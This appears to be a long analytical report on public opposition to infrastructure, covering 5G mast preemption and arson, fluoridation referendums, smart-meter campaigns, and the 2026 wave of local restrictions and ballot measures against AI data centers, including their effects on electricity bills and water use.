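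The arson attacks on masts in 2020 are weak evidence that preemption angers people, because they coincided with rumours that 5G caused Covid-19 and happened in several countries with different planning rules. A better test would compare towns that were allowed to consider health with similar towns that were not. The 1996 Act makes this difficult in the United States because it applied to every town at once. Preemption plausibly adds to public anger, but nobody can say how much.

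### The case for deciding nationally

Supporters of preemption argue that a mast serves people passing through a town as well as its residents, so a gap in coverage affects both. They also point to the effects of local fees. When one city tried to charge $20,000 for each small cell plus $6,000 a year, the company stopped building there. At 800,000 small cells, an annual fee of $6,000 would cost the industry $4.8 billion a year, while the FCC's $270 would cost $216 million. The FCC argued that fees paid to big cities leave companies with less to spend in poorer or more remote places, and cited economists who estimated that limiting fees could free $2.4 billion for areas where building had not been profitable.

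Supporters also point to the number of governments that could veto a project. The Ninth Circuit counted 89,000 state and local governments under the FCC's rules and thought it nearly impossible to examine each one's fees separately. Even if most of them were reasonable, a company could spend years arguing the same points in one town after another. Radio waves affect the body in the same way everywhere, few towns employ anyone who can assess the research, and studies of people near masts have mostly been reassuring, so a single national exposure limit set by specialists makes better sense than thousands of local ones.

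State and local governments dispute the first part of this argument, denying in Broadband Breakfast's *Wireless Industry Wants FCC to Cap Local Permitting Fees, Impose Shot Clocks* (2025) that their rules hold up networks. Judge Daniel Bress, who dissented on fees in the Portland case, thought the FCC had not adequately explained why every fee above a town's costs would effectively prohibit service. The $2.4 billion estimate also depends on companies choosing to spend their savings in places they had previously considered unprofitable.

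The argument from science supports a national limit, but it does not justify leaving objections unanswered. A national body that takes a question away from towns becomes the only place where residents can get an answer, so it has a stronger duty to give one. The D.C. Circuit found that the FCC had failed in this duty on everything except cancer. The Dutch Senate did better when it took up privacy objections to compulsory smart meters. Towns could still measure emissions near homes, publish the results and pass on residents' questions without setting limits of their own.

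The FCC has since moved to restrict local power further. In September 2025 it proposed new rules on changes to existing masts and asked whether to tighten its deadlines and apply them more widely (FCC, 2025). A think tank, the International Center for Law & Economics, wants the small-cell deadlines and fee caps to cover larger towers. If a town missed a deadline, the application might be approved automatically, a remedy that companies failed to win in 2020. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules* (2026) reported that most of the opposition came from local governments and that the FCC was aiming for the final rules to take effect on November 2, 2026.

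In September 2026 the FCC also voted to cut back environmental reviews of wireless projects (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments*). The FCC's *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026) cites an industry estimate that permitting under the old rules would cost more than $2 billion over ten years. The change may save money, but residents will have fewer official chances to object before construction starts.

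## How opposition organizes: votes, local bans and attacks

In early January 1945, people in Grand Rapids complained that fluoridated water was giving them rashes and making them gain weight, but the city did not start adding fluoride until January 25. Officials can answer or ignore such complaints one at a time. Complaints become a movement when people who share them find one another, agree on a demand and take it to someone who can grant it. Opponents of fluoride and smart meters did this by forcing votes, persuading towns and states to pass bans, and forming alliances with groups they otherwise had little in common with. A few people who feared 5G set fire to phone masts instead, but their crimes are poor evidence about the many more who signed petitions or voted.

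### Why voters rejected what councils approved

In a referendum, residents vote directly on a question such as whether to fluoridate their water. In 2003 Chadwick, Lamia and Zaro-Moore reviewed the research on fluoridation referendums for the CDC, which wanted to help towns considering fluoridation. Their figures come from earlier counts and cover several periods.

| Period | Referendums on fluoridation | Share won by supporters | Share won by supporters when councils or other officials decided |
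|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1967 | 1,009 | 41% | no figure |
| 1980–1988 | 150 | 36% | about 75% |
| 1989–1994 | 32 | 59% | no figure |
| 2000 election cycle | 23 | 39% | 91% (10 of 11) |

Councils approved fluoridation far more often than voters did, but the two columns cover different towns. Chadwick and colleagues describe how opponents sent local politicians so many letters and petitions that the politicians passed the question to the voters. Where few people objected, the council could decide on its own. Referendums therefore tended to take place where opposition was already strong, which would produce some of the gap even if voters and councillors held the same views.

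The best-known explanation comes from *The Politics of Community Conflict* (1969), a study of more than 700 cities by Crain, Katz and Rosenthal, which found that the form of local government mattered a great deal. Cities where parties contested local elections and residents had little say between elections usually adopted fluoridation. Cities where candidates ran without party labels and residents had more ways to take part were more likely to hold a referendum, and so to reject fluoridation. Martin quotes the study's conclusion that "broad popular participation ... spells defeat to fluoridation." An earlier paper by Crain and Rosenthal found that middle-class cities had more trouble adopting it than poor or very wealthy ones. They thought this was because middle-class residents were easy to mobilize and their politicians were cautious.

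The behaviour of local leaders also affected the result. Fluoridation was more likely to pass if the mayor and civic organizations supported it, and a later study found the same in towns of 1,000 to 10,000 people. Political scientists built these findings into a "community conflict" model of how a popular proposal loses:

1. An established group, such as the local dentists, persuades officials to put fluoridation on the ballot, and early polls favour it.
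2. The campaign draws in people from outside the usual political circles, who see the proposal as a threat to their values.
3. The argument becomes bitter, and the mayor and other leaders stop speaking up for the proposal.
4. Voters take the leaders' silence as a sign that something is wrong, and vote no.

The simplest rival explanation is Sapolsky's, that voters in doubt tend to vote no. Opinion is less settled in referendums than in elections with candidates and parties, and one comparison across countries found that it moved about 50 percent more during referendum campaigns. Sapolsky's explanation accounts for the fall in support, but not for why doubts took hold in some towns and faded in others. The community conflict model can explain that difference, because doubt should spread more easily when the leaders who proposed the measure have gone quiet.

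Low turnout may be another cause of defeat. The American Dental Association's *Fluoridation Facts* (2025) still lists it as one, along with special elections that few people notice. Older people vote more than the young and tend to think fluoridation is for children, while the poorer families who would benefit most vote less. Polls also include people who later don't vote, so turnout could explain part of the drop between early polls and the result. It cannot be the whole explanation, since supporters lost 14 of 23 ballot measures in the 2000 cycle, when Americans were also electing a president.

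Supporters of fluoridation often blame defeats on one-sided campaigning. The American Dental Association says that defeats usually follow a "barrage of fear-inspiring allegations" from a small, well-organized group. Opponents did make unfounded claims, including that fluoride was linked to AIDS. But supporters could organize too. In La Crosse, Wisconsin, their 34-member coalition met twice a month for five months before winning a 1988 referendum. They avoided public debates because they thought debates would make their opponents look credible.

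Voters also heard both sides in the news. *Fluoridation advocacy in referenda where media coverage is balanced yet biased* (2018) examined 234 articles about 11 referendums in three American cities between 1956 and 2013. I Like My Teeth, a campaign for fluoridation, reports in *Helpful Lessons from CWF Referenda* that the coverage generally balanced arguments for and against. The campaign objects that this made the science look evenly divided.

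The wording of a ballot question can also matter. In 1978 voters in Portland, Oregon, approved "fluoridation of municipal water supply". Two years later opponents put forward a measure that "eliminates mandatory fluoridation of city water", so anyone who wanted fluoride had to vote no. The measure passed, and a survey of 300 voters afterwards found that many had been confused about which way to vote. In September 2012 Portland's council voted 5–0 to fluoridate. According to High Country News, the council was confident that the city had changed, but voters rejected fluoridation again in 2013.

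The most convincing of these explanations is that voters had doubts and their leaders stayed silent, though much of the evidence dates from the 1950s and 1960s. The American Dental Association says that most American votes on fluoridation now succeed. If so, the old pattern of defeats has weakened.

Some dental health advocates concluded from the research that they should avoid referendums "at all costs" and try to keep the controversy small enough for a council to settle. Sandman, the risk communication specialist, instead recommended sharing control with the public, even though this made referendums more likely. He scored fluoridation on 13 qualities that affect public outrage and got a total of minus 7, with the worst marks for lack of control, lack of trust and closed sources of information. A council that keeps the decision to itself will probably succeed in introducing fluoride, but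 it also gives opponents a fair complaint that it didn't consult the public.

### Statewide bans and the return of fluoride in Calgary

Opponents long fought fluoridation mainly town by town, but in 2025 they won statewide bans in Utah and Florida. Utah's ban took effect on May 7. NewsNation's *Utah bans fluoride in public drinking water, a first in the US* reports that Governor Spencer Cox compared fluoridation to being medicated by the government, and that lawmakers also objected to its cost. The same law lets pharmacists prescribe fluoride to residents who want it, according to MultiState, a government relations firm. Florida followed later that month. Its governor, Ron DeSantis, had called fluoridation "forced medication", according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Florida moves to ban fluoride from public drinking water* (2025).

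Both governors were using the old argument about mass medication, but a statewide ban also preempts towns where most residents would vote for fluoride.

Lawmakers introduced similar bills in at least 19 other states in 2025, ProPublica reported, and new proposals followed in Arizona and South Carolina early in 2026. Utah and Florida were the only states to ban fluoridation in 2025, according to CareQuest (2026), an oral health organization that supports fluoridation. Its map of state policy showed more proposals under consideration in May 2026. In October, Texas Comptroller Don Huffines announced a review of the state's fluoridation, citing financial, moral and health consequences, according to *Texas Comptroller to Review Fluoridation* (Rykowski, 2026).

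On December 1, Terrell (2026) complained in *Bills to Remove Fluoride From Water Getting Watered Down* that dental and public health groups had weakened or killed bills to ban fluoridation. The article appeared in The New American, a magazine that opposes fluoridation, so this is one side's account, but it fits the gap between the number of bills and the number of bans in 2025. Doubt helps opponents when a town votes on whether to add fluoride, but it may now help supporters, because a hesitant lawmaker who votes no on a ban leaves fluoride in the water.

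Calgary, in Canada, reversed the usual roles of council and voters. The city began fluoridating in 1991, and its council stopped in 2011. CTV News' *Fluoride will return to Calgary water after 13-2 vote by council* lists public votes on fluoride in 1957, 1961, 1966, 1971, 1989 and 1999, but none in 2011. In a seventh vote in October 2021, 62 percent supported fluoridation, according to the City of Calgary. The council then voted 13–2 to bring it back.

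Several explanations for lost referendums could also account for this win. Calgary voted during a regular city election rather than a special election that few people notice. Its residents were familiar with fluoridated water, having lived with it for 20 years, and tooth decay had risen after the council ended fluoridation. One city's result is not enough to tell which of these factors mattered most.

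The vote did not end the dispute either. Calgary did not resume fluoridation until June 30, 2025, almost four years later. The cost of the project had risen from 10.1 million to 28.1 million Canadian dollars, according to Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine's *Fluoride returns to Calgary's taps, but court injunction looms*. By then an opposition group, Safe Water Calgary, was asking a court to stop fluoridation.

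### Health campaigners and conservatives against the same meter

Few utilities put smart meters to a vote, so opponents needed allies to press regulators and local councils instead. Hess (2014), in *Smart meters and public acceptance*, studied who these opponents were in the United States and Canada. He started with 87 websites listed by the EMF Safety Network, the group whose leader had exposed PG&E's Devereaux, and dropped 12 that were incomplete or no longer working. Health was the only or main objection for 31 of the remaining 75, and the other 44 combined it with complaints about privacy, cost, fires or security. Only seven sites belonged to right-wing groups, which concentrated on privacy and government intrusion. Some of these groups believed that the government planned to spy on individuals.

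That list probably exaggerates the role of health fears because it came from a campaign against radio exposure, which would be more likely to know about groups that shared its concern. But Hess also examined 120 distinct news reports of public opposition in seven states and British Columbia, of which 94 mentioned health, 39 cost and 38 privacy. Michigan's regulator found a similar order in 397 public comments, where 77 percent of the objections concerned health and 49 percent privacy.

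The alliance against smart meters could be broad. At one protest in Los Angeles, members of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against big government, joined members of Occupy, a left-wing movement against economic inequality. Statewide coalitions tended to list every objection they could, and Hess saw this as a way to attract more supporters. Opponents could agree on a demand more easily than on a reason, since someone afraid of radio waves and someone afraid of government spying could both ask for the old meter back.

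The same compromise would not have equally satisfied opponents worried about health and those worried about privacy. A wired meter removes the radio signal but still records when a household is at home. A wireless meter that reports once a day protects privacy better but still transmits. Hess expected that a right to refuse the meter would calm privacy objections more than health ones, because the neighbours' meters would still transmit.

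These coalitions often worked through local government. In California, four counties, nine cities and a tribal community declared smart meters illegal within their borders, and more than 30 other cities and towns asked utilities to stop installing them. In British Columbia, 59 municipalities passed resolutions calling for a moratorium or a right to refuse. The utility, BC Hydro, ignored an earlier vote by the province's union of municipalities. By January 2013 it had installed 1.7 million meters, about 95 percent of the total, and only then agreed not to install the remaining 85,000 without the owners' permission. The resolutions came too late or had too little force to keep the meters out of most homes.

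From these cases Hess proposed several conditions under which opposition grows stronger:

- **No right to refuse.** Opposition was strong in British Columbia, California and Maine, where utilities at first gave customers no opt-out. A rapid rollout, as in British Columbia, could make it worse.
- **Wireless meters.** Idaho's utility sent its readings by wire, and Hess found only scattered individual objections there. European utilities also mostly used power lines, which may help explain why health fears seemed weaker in Europe.
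- **A party out of power.** American conservatives linked the meters to the Obama administration, but in British Columbia it was the left-wing opposition that took up the issue against a right-wing government.

He also expected opponents to move on to related demands after winning an opt-out. In Maine they turned to abolishing the fee for it.

Hess presents these as hypotheses, and they are reasonable. His main cases cannot test them, because he chose seven states that had already adopted an opt-out and the Canadian province with the most active opposition. Finding out what makes opposition stronger would also require studying places where nobody organized. Idaho is his closest example, but its utility also read the meters only four times a day and did not sell customers' data, so its use of wires may not be what kept people calm.

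Most opponents in his study held meetings, passed resolutions and went to court. Some in British Columbia locked their old meters and put up signs. By contrast, Thelma Taormina, the founder of a conservative group in Houston, used a gun to stop an installer from entering her property.

### The mast fires of April 2020

Britain's 5G attacks began during the first weeks of its Covid-19 lockdown. On April 2, 2020, somebody set fire to a mast in Birmingham. The next evening, a telecommunications box and a mast caught fire in Liverpool within about an hour of each other. The New York Times' *How a 5G Coronavirus Conspiracy Theory Fueled Arson and Harassment in Britain* counted more than 30 acts of arson and vandalism that month and about 80 other incidents of people harassing telecom technicians at work, based on police reports and a trade group.

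These are counts of incidents, so they do not show how many people took part. One person can burn several masts, and a trade group has good reason to collect every case it hears about. Government officials blamed the attacks on the theory that 5G was spreading the coronavirus. The timing makes that plausible for the wave as a whole, but establishing the motive for a particular fire usually requires an arrest and some evidence of what the person believed.

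The harassment of technicians is easy to overlook beside the fires. They had no say in where masts went or whether the country should have 5G, and they were keeping phones working while most people were confined to their homes. Officials also warned that the fires were disrupting emergency services.

### From belief through anger to violence

For *Pylons ablaze*, Jolley and Paterson (2020) surveyed 601 people in Britain on April 10, while the mast fires were still in the news. Participants rated how strongly they believed 5G was linked to Covid-19 and how angry they felt at that moment. They then read a short news report about the fires and said whether the fires were justified and how likely they were to do something similar. Finally, they answered questions about paranoia, the feeling that other people are out to get them personally. Nearly all answers were on a scale from 1 (lowest) to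 7.

The researchers expected that believing powerful people are secretly causing harm would make people angry, and that anger would make violence seem more justified, especially to people who are also paranoid. The answers fitted this pattern. People who believed this more strongly were angrier, and angrier people were more accepting of violence. The link between anger and accepting violence was strongest among the most paranoid.

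However, anger explained very little of the link between belief and approval. Each additional point of belief went with about 0.44 of a point more approval of the mast fires, and only 0.01 of that ran through anger. One reason may be that the survey asked about anger in general, not anger with phone companies or the government. The researchers suggest that a more specific question might show a larger effect.

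Approval was also rare. On average, participants rated how justified the fires were at 1.72 and their willingness to do something similar at 1.23. For the second average to be that low, at least three-quarters of them must have chosen the lowest possible answer. So even among people who accept the theory, few are likely to attack anything.

The study was correlational and measured beliefs and attitudes at a single time, so it cannot show that the theory caused anyone to approve of violence. People who already liked the idea of attacking masts might have adopted the theory as an excuse, or the strain of the lockdown might have encouraged both. The researchers controlled for age, gender, education, experience of Covid-19 and a general tendency to believe in conspiracies, but they could not rule out all other explanations. They recommended experiments and studies that follow people over time.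 The survey also measured only what people said they might do, which is very different from committing arson.

### Conspiracy theories about a seaside plaza

Belief in a conspiracy does not always go with support for violence. *Conspiracy Theories About Local Political Issues* (Douglas, Green and colleagues, 2025) examines two local disputes. In Herne Bay, a seaside town in Kent, the county council closed part of the main seafront road in January 2024 to make a pedestrian plaza. Around 700 residents went to a meeting about it, more signed a petition to reopen the road, and people in local Facebook groups accused councillors of taking bribes. The other dispute was over London's Ultra Low Emission Zone, which charges drivers of more polluting vehicles. Vandals calling themselves "bladerunners" had damaged many of the cameras that enforce it.

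The researchers surveyed 424 members of Herne Bay Facebook groups and 421 Londoners. In both places, people who believed the local conspiracy theories were angrier about the information they had received, felt less able to influence local politics and were more likely to believe in other conspiracies. But after the researchers controlled for the other factors they had measured, believers were no more willing than other respondents to attack people, damage property, complain to a politician or join a campaign.

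In Herne Bay, the people who planned ordinary political action were those who disliked the plaza, thought the issue important and were angry about the lack of information. That anger was not associated with plans for violence. As the earlier evidence on consultation also suggests, residents who feel that officials have not kept them informed may become active opponents without believing in a conspiracy or wanting to damage property.

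Conspiracy theories could still be harmful despite these results. If believing in a plot makes people angry, and the anger makes them act, then controlling for anger removes part of the belief's effect. Very few people in Herne Bay admitted any willingness to use violence, which makes a link hard to detect. The Facebook members were volunteers, and this study was correlational too. It is still a useful check on the 5G findings, because disputes over roads or traffic charges are more typical of local politics than theories about the cause of a pandemic.

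The council agreed in July 2024 to reopen the road and keep the plaza for special events. The residents' meeting and petition were public and lawful, and many people in the campaign were not acting on the Facebook rumours.

### Judging attacks and threats tied to AI

The same distinctions apply to violence against AI companies, their employees or data centers, because the target does not establish the motive. A fire at a data center site could have been set by an opponent of AI, a thief or a dismissed worker, or it could be an accident. Police evidence, a court's findings or the attacker's own messages can establish the motive. Until such evidence emerges, the motive is unknown, even in a town where many people oppose the project.

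Even if an attacker's motive were proven, it would apply only to that person. Residents who vote against a data center or ask for a moratorium are doing what Calgary's voters and British Columbia's municipalities did. An attack by someone who shares their objections does not weaken those objections, and officials should still answer the residents. Organizers can make the distinction clearer by condemning threats promptly, and companies can do so by reporting threats to the police without attributing them to a whole movement.

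## Opposition to AI data centers

Data centers are the form of AI most like a waterworks or a phone mast, and they draw similar complaints. Residents distrust the company, fear for their health and resent how officials made the decision. An American town can usually refuse a data center, though it cannot refuse a phone mast over concerns about its radio waves. In 2026, hundreds of local governments restricted data centers.

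### How many people object

In March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, 48 percent strongly, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001. The wording may explain part of the gap. The nuclear question (Gallup 2026) describes the plant as a way to provide electricity, which everyone uses, while the data center question was about artificial intelligence, which many people dislike.

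Other polls found less opposition. In a September survey, 46 percent opposed a local data center and 26 percent supported one, which still put data centers last among ten kinds of development, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026). On a 0-to-1 scale of support, a poll from Harvard's Salata Institute put data centers at 0.51, almost exactly neutral, ahead of petrochemical plants but behind car factories and warehouses. Measured opposition therefore depends on who conducts the poll and how, but the trend is clearer. In two Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults who thought data centers mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30 to 49 percent between January and August 2026, according to Kennedy's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026).

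Fortune (2026) reported that only 8 percent of opponents live near a data center. This does not prove that opponents are uninformed about data centers, because few Americans of any opinion live near one, and residents who object to a proposed data center do so before it is built.

People who speak at public hearings are more hostile to data centers than people who answer polls. American Sentiment's *America on Data Centers* collects 10,202 comments from 906 local government meetings in 2026. Of these, 90.5 percent opposed data centers, 7 percent favoured them and the rest asked questions. Nobody spoke in favour at 73 percent of the meetings, and union members were the only group that mostly supported the projects. Prophecy Gov, a San Francisco startup, runs the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *'America hates data centers'*. People with a grievance are more likely to attend council meetings,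 so the 90.5 percent figure exaggerates opposition among residents as a whole.

Local officials tend to speak more favorably about data centers than the public does. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, used a language model to classify about 10,000 passages from 1,707 local meetings. Positive passages led negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points where only officials spoke, but negative passages led by about 60 points where the public did most of the talking. The model sometimes misclassified neutral passages as taking a side, but in a hand-checked sample it rarely confused support with opposition. The same split between officials and the public appeared over fluoridation, which councils approved far more often than voters did.

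Opponents are also organizing quickly. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 between January and March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the same three months, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Data Center Watch belongs to a consulting firm that advises clients on political risk, so it benefits commercially if the risk looks large. A stricter count by Heatmap News, cited in Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026), found 20 cancellations in the same quarter. Both counts could be right if most of the 75 projects were only delayed.

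### Do local restrictions stop construction?

*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) is the most detailed study of what this opposition achieves. It lists 2,191 data center projects and matches them to 603 local restrictions in 445 counties. Many of the restrictions are moratoria, and local governments adopted 534 of the 603 in 2026.

Of the 445 counties, 256 had no recorded project when they first acted. Their councils were preparing for developers who might come. Even so, restrictions were more common in counties with a recorded project (27 percent) than in the rest (10 percent).

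Where a project was announced first, most counties that adopted a restriction did so quickly. Miklian studied 274 counties before and after their first project was announced and compared them with counties that had none. Thirty-three counties adopted a first restriction in the month of the announcement or the five months after it, and nine did so in the following six months. Announcements and restrictions both multiplied in 2026, so he compared counties within the same calendar month, and the early peak remained.

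He then asked whether early restrictions kept developers from building. The answer depends heavily on how one makes the comparison.

| Projects | Number | Construction started by October 2026 | Chance of having started, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction in the county within six months | 788 | 370 (47%) | Baseline |
| Restriction within six months | 110 | 18 (16%) | 7.89 points lower |
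| Of the 110, opposition recorded before the restriction | 71 | 17 (24%) | 1.35 points lower |
| Of the 110, no opposition recorded before it | 39 | 1 (3%) | 20.16 points lower |

The raw gap between 16 and 47 percent is 31 points, but it partly reflects a comparison of new projects with old ones. Developers announced 86 of the 110 restricted projects in 2026, and a project announced in June would seldom have broken ground by October, with or without a restriction. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and allowed for their size, the gap shrank by about three-quarters, to 7.89 points.

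The 95 percent interval around that estimate runs from 16.75 points lower to 1.99 points higher, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in construction to a slight increase. The best single estimate is still a reduction, so the result doesn't show that restrictions fail, and more time may settle the matter. A council that cites "16 against 47" as the effect of a moratorium is claiming much more than the study supports.

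Developers cancelled 24 of the 110 restricted projects, but ten of those cancellations came before the restriction, so the restriction cannot have caused them. In another six cases, both happened in the same month. Miklian also matched projects to restrictions by county, although a city's moratorium does not bind a site outside its limits. The 110 include a project in Independence, Missouri, that was already under review and that the city exempted from its pause.

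Miklian had expected restrictions to work best where residents had organized beforehand, but found the opposite. He suggests that residents often organize only after a developer applies for a permit, when a moratorium on new applications is too late to stop the project. In March 2026, for example, the council of Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for large data centers for 180 days. This gave residents who wanted better rules time to write them, but two projects that other residents wanted to stop were already seeking permits and continued under the old rules.

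His paper concludes that communities do better if they act within six months, if local news outlets are strong and if neighbouring places have already succeeded. The first claim is plausible but rests on the uncertain estimate above. The evidence on neighbours is also inconclusive because it depends on five adoptions.

### One defeat or none on the November ballots

On November 3, 2026, voters in many towns and counties decided ballot questions about data centers, and published counts of these questions differ. Miklian found 42 questions in 39 jurisdictions across eight states, and the restrictive side won every one. It took between 60.1 and 88.3 percent of the vote, with a median of 77.2 percent. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. Williams (2026), in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*, also counted 41 and reported one win for the industry.

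| Count | What it covers | Measures | Industry wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miklian | Questions specifically about data centers, November 3 | 42 | 0 |
| CNBC | Measures on data centers, November 3 | 41 | 1 |
| Fortune | Measures on data centers in the November election | 45 | 1 |
| Ballotpedia | All of 2026 up to November 13 | 47 | 1 |

The Fortune figure comes from Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026), and the Ballotpedia figure comes from McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026). The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo. According to Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026), the measure there would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large development,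 whatever its type. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105.

Miklian counted only questions specifically about data centers, which is very probably why his list omits Harwood. The two counts use different definitions, and neither is wrong. His list covers eight states and CNBC's covers ten, so they must differ on other measures.

The Harwood vote was a weak endorsement of data centers. The city had already rezoned 320 acres for a data center by the developer Applied Digital, and the measure would not have affected that project. The mayor, who opposed the measure, objected to treating the vote as a referendum on data centers. Residents who supported the measure blamed the result on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

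Sapolsky attributed the defeats of fluoridation referendums to voters in doubt voting no. That explanation may fit Harwood, where "no" meant leaving the rules unchanged, but it does not fit most of the November results. Miklian lists 29 questions that proposed a ban, a moratorium or some other restriction, and voters approved all of them. Polls already showed opposition to the projects in the spring, so campaigns did not have to turn a friendly public against them. However, opponents choose where to force a vote, and they will tend to choose places where they expect to win.

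### Secrecy, short notice and state power

Complaints about process are nearly as common as complaints about water. Someone objected to a lack of transparency at 76 percent of the meetings in the American Sentiment database, and someone called the review rushed at 68 percent. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) sorted Reddit arguments against data centers and found that 42.8 percent concerned resource use and 34.2 percent concerned disputed siting and secrecy.

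Secrecy about data center projects usually comes from nondisclosure agreements, in which officials promise not to reveal a company's name or plans. Companies have ordinary reasons for wanting these agreements, such as keeping landowners from raising their prices when they learn that Google is the buyer. But residents cannot comment on a project they have not heard of. In Hermantown, Minnesota, residents said that the city had quietly changed its zoning so that a data center would count as light industry, and had never disclosed that Google was behind the project. *Real Fears, Travelling Facts* (Adhikari, 2026) reports that they learned of the nondisclosure agreements through public-records requests.

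A Wisconsin utility asked the state to approve a contract to supply a data center and blacked out much of the filing. More than two-thirds of commenters wanted the regulator to reject the contract, according to Sierra Club's *The Data is In* (2026). The Sierra Club campaigns on the issue, and its supporters may have written many of the comments.

Even without secrecy, notice can be short. Miklian found 15 counties where reporters had published the date of an upcoming hearing, vote or meeting, and the median notice was 12 days. Local journalism also affected whether people heard in time. Reporters had covered a project by the month it first appeared in his records in 60 percent of counties with at least three local outlets and 40 percent of counties with fewer. Once a council has made a deal with a developer, it can still hear objections, but it is mostly defending the deal. In Waterloo, Iowa,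 residents pressed for a pause after discovering that the city had already offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar.

Some politicians have responded to these complaints. Fortune (2026) reported that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, barred state agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements and required local approval for AI data centers. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it in April 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Water, electricity remain major data center concerns, survey says* (2026).

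State preemption can help either supporters or opponents of data centers. Miklian's file of state policy contains 438 data center bills, and Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) lists preemption among the patterns common to local disputes. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that Texas Governor Greg Abbott announced a moratorium until state regulators had audited every project, which also takes the decision away from Texas towns that want a data center. The federal government has less control over data centers than over 5G masts because local authorities issue most of the permits, but it does own land. In September the Interior Department told officials to look for public land suitable for data centers, according to *The AI Boom Comes for America's Public Lands* (Our Public Lands & Waters, 2026).

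Developers have also sued towns over bans and moratoriums, arguing that officials exceeded their powers. TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* reports that a developer in one Pennsylvania town, faced with 43 conditions, walked out of the talks and then applied again, which the council called "approval by tantrum".

Better procedure would satisfy only some opponents. The majorities for outright bans show that many voters want no data center, however fairly the council proceeds, and Harwood's voters rejected a measure that dealt only with procedure.

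### Promises that residents do not believe

Developers promise jobs, tax revenue and protection from higher bills, and many residents reject all three promises. Speakers voiced distrust of the company at 70 percent of the meetings in the American Sentiment database. Many also accused officials of corruption. The startup behind the database calls these accusations "overwhelmingly false", but its verdict on so many local claims deserves some caution.

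*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that residents don't believe companies' assurances and would still object if they did, because their real objection is to something else. These are separate claims, since an independent auditor might win over a resident who only distrusts the company, but not one who dislikes AI.

Some evidence supports the second claim. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia, describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to consider a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. It concludes that people weighed the pros and cons of the other three but judged the whole AI industry when they considered a data center. If so, a developer could keep every local promise and still face opposition from people who object to the AI industry.

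Data centers seem to win more support where earlier projects have delivered benefits. In Bossier Parish, Louisiana, Adhikari counted 23 favourable mentions of big technology companies' data centers and no unfavourable ones. Council members there praised an Amazon site across the river that had brought 500 construction jobs and 270 permanent ones. Officials tend to be friendlier than residents, but these were citing jobs that a project had already brought. Abbott's audits in Texas could show whether an independent answer persuades people where a company's does not.

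### Electricity bills

Data centers used about 4.4 percent of American electricity, up from 1.9 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Two-thirds of respondents in the Salata Institute's poll expected a new data center to raise electricity prices. Whether prices rise depends on how much spare capacity the grid has.

Customers pay for power stations and lines as well as for electricity. If a grid has spare capacity, a large new customer shares those fixed costs and everyone else's price can fall. That appears to have happened up to 2024. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that average prices, after inflation, tended to fall where demand grew fastest. Their study covered demand growth from every source and averaged prices over all customers, so it cannot rule out higher bills for households in a particular place.

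If the grid has no spare capacity, someone has to pay to add it. Virginia has more data centers than any other state. In December 2024 its legislature's audit commission reported that data centers were covering their costs under existing rates, but estimated that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040, before inflation.

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions that pay power stations to be available when demand peaks. In the auction for the year beginning June 2025, the price rose about ninefold. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centers added about $9.3 billion to the auction's total cost, which utilities pass on to customers.

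Residents who said in 2024 that data centers had already raised electricity bills across the country were probably wrong. There is now a good case that data centers have raised bills in PJM's area, although hot summers, fuel prices and the cost of replacing old lines also raise them. Many opponents ask the narrower question of who pays when a utility improves its infrastructure for a developer. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune, asked this and expected the answer to be the utility's ordinary customers.

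### Water, noise and air

Water was the most common subject in the comment database, raised in 36 percent of comments. Data centers use relatively little water nationally. Fortune reported that they consumed an estimated 17 billion gallons in 2023, three times the 2014 figure but less than half of what American public water systems draw in a single day. That estimate excludes the water that power stations use to generate electricity for data centers.

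National totals for water use don't show whether a county with a small reservoir can supply a data center. In *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers*, Ren (2026) told Vermont legislators about Newton County, Georgia, where a new data center asked for 6 million gallons a day, more than the county had available. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the water authority said. Actual use may be much lower than the requested maximum, but a utility has to be able to supply that maximum on the hottest day. Ren adds that cooling without water uses more electricity and strains the grid during summer peaks, so a developer who resolves complaints about water may worsen those about electricity. Virginia's audit commission found that most data centers there used no more water than a large office building, while a few used far more.

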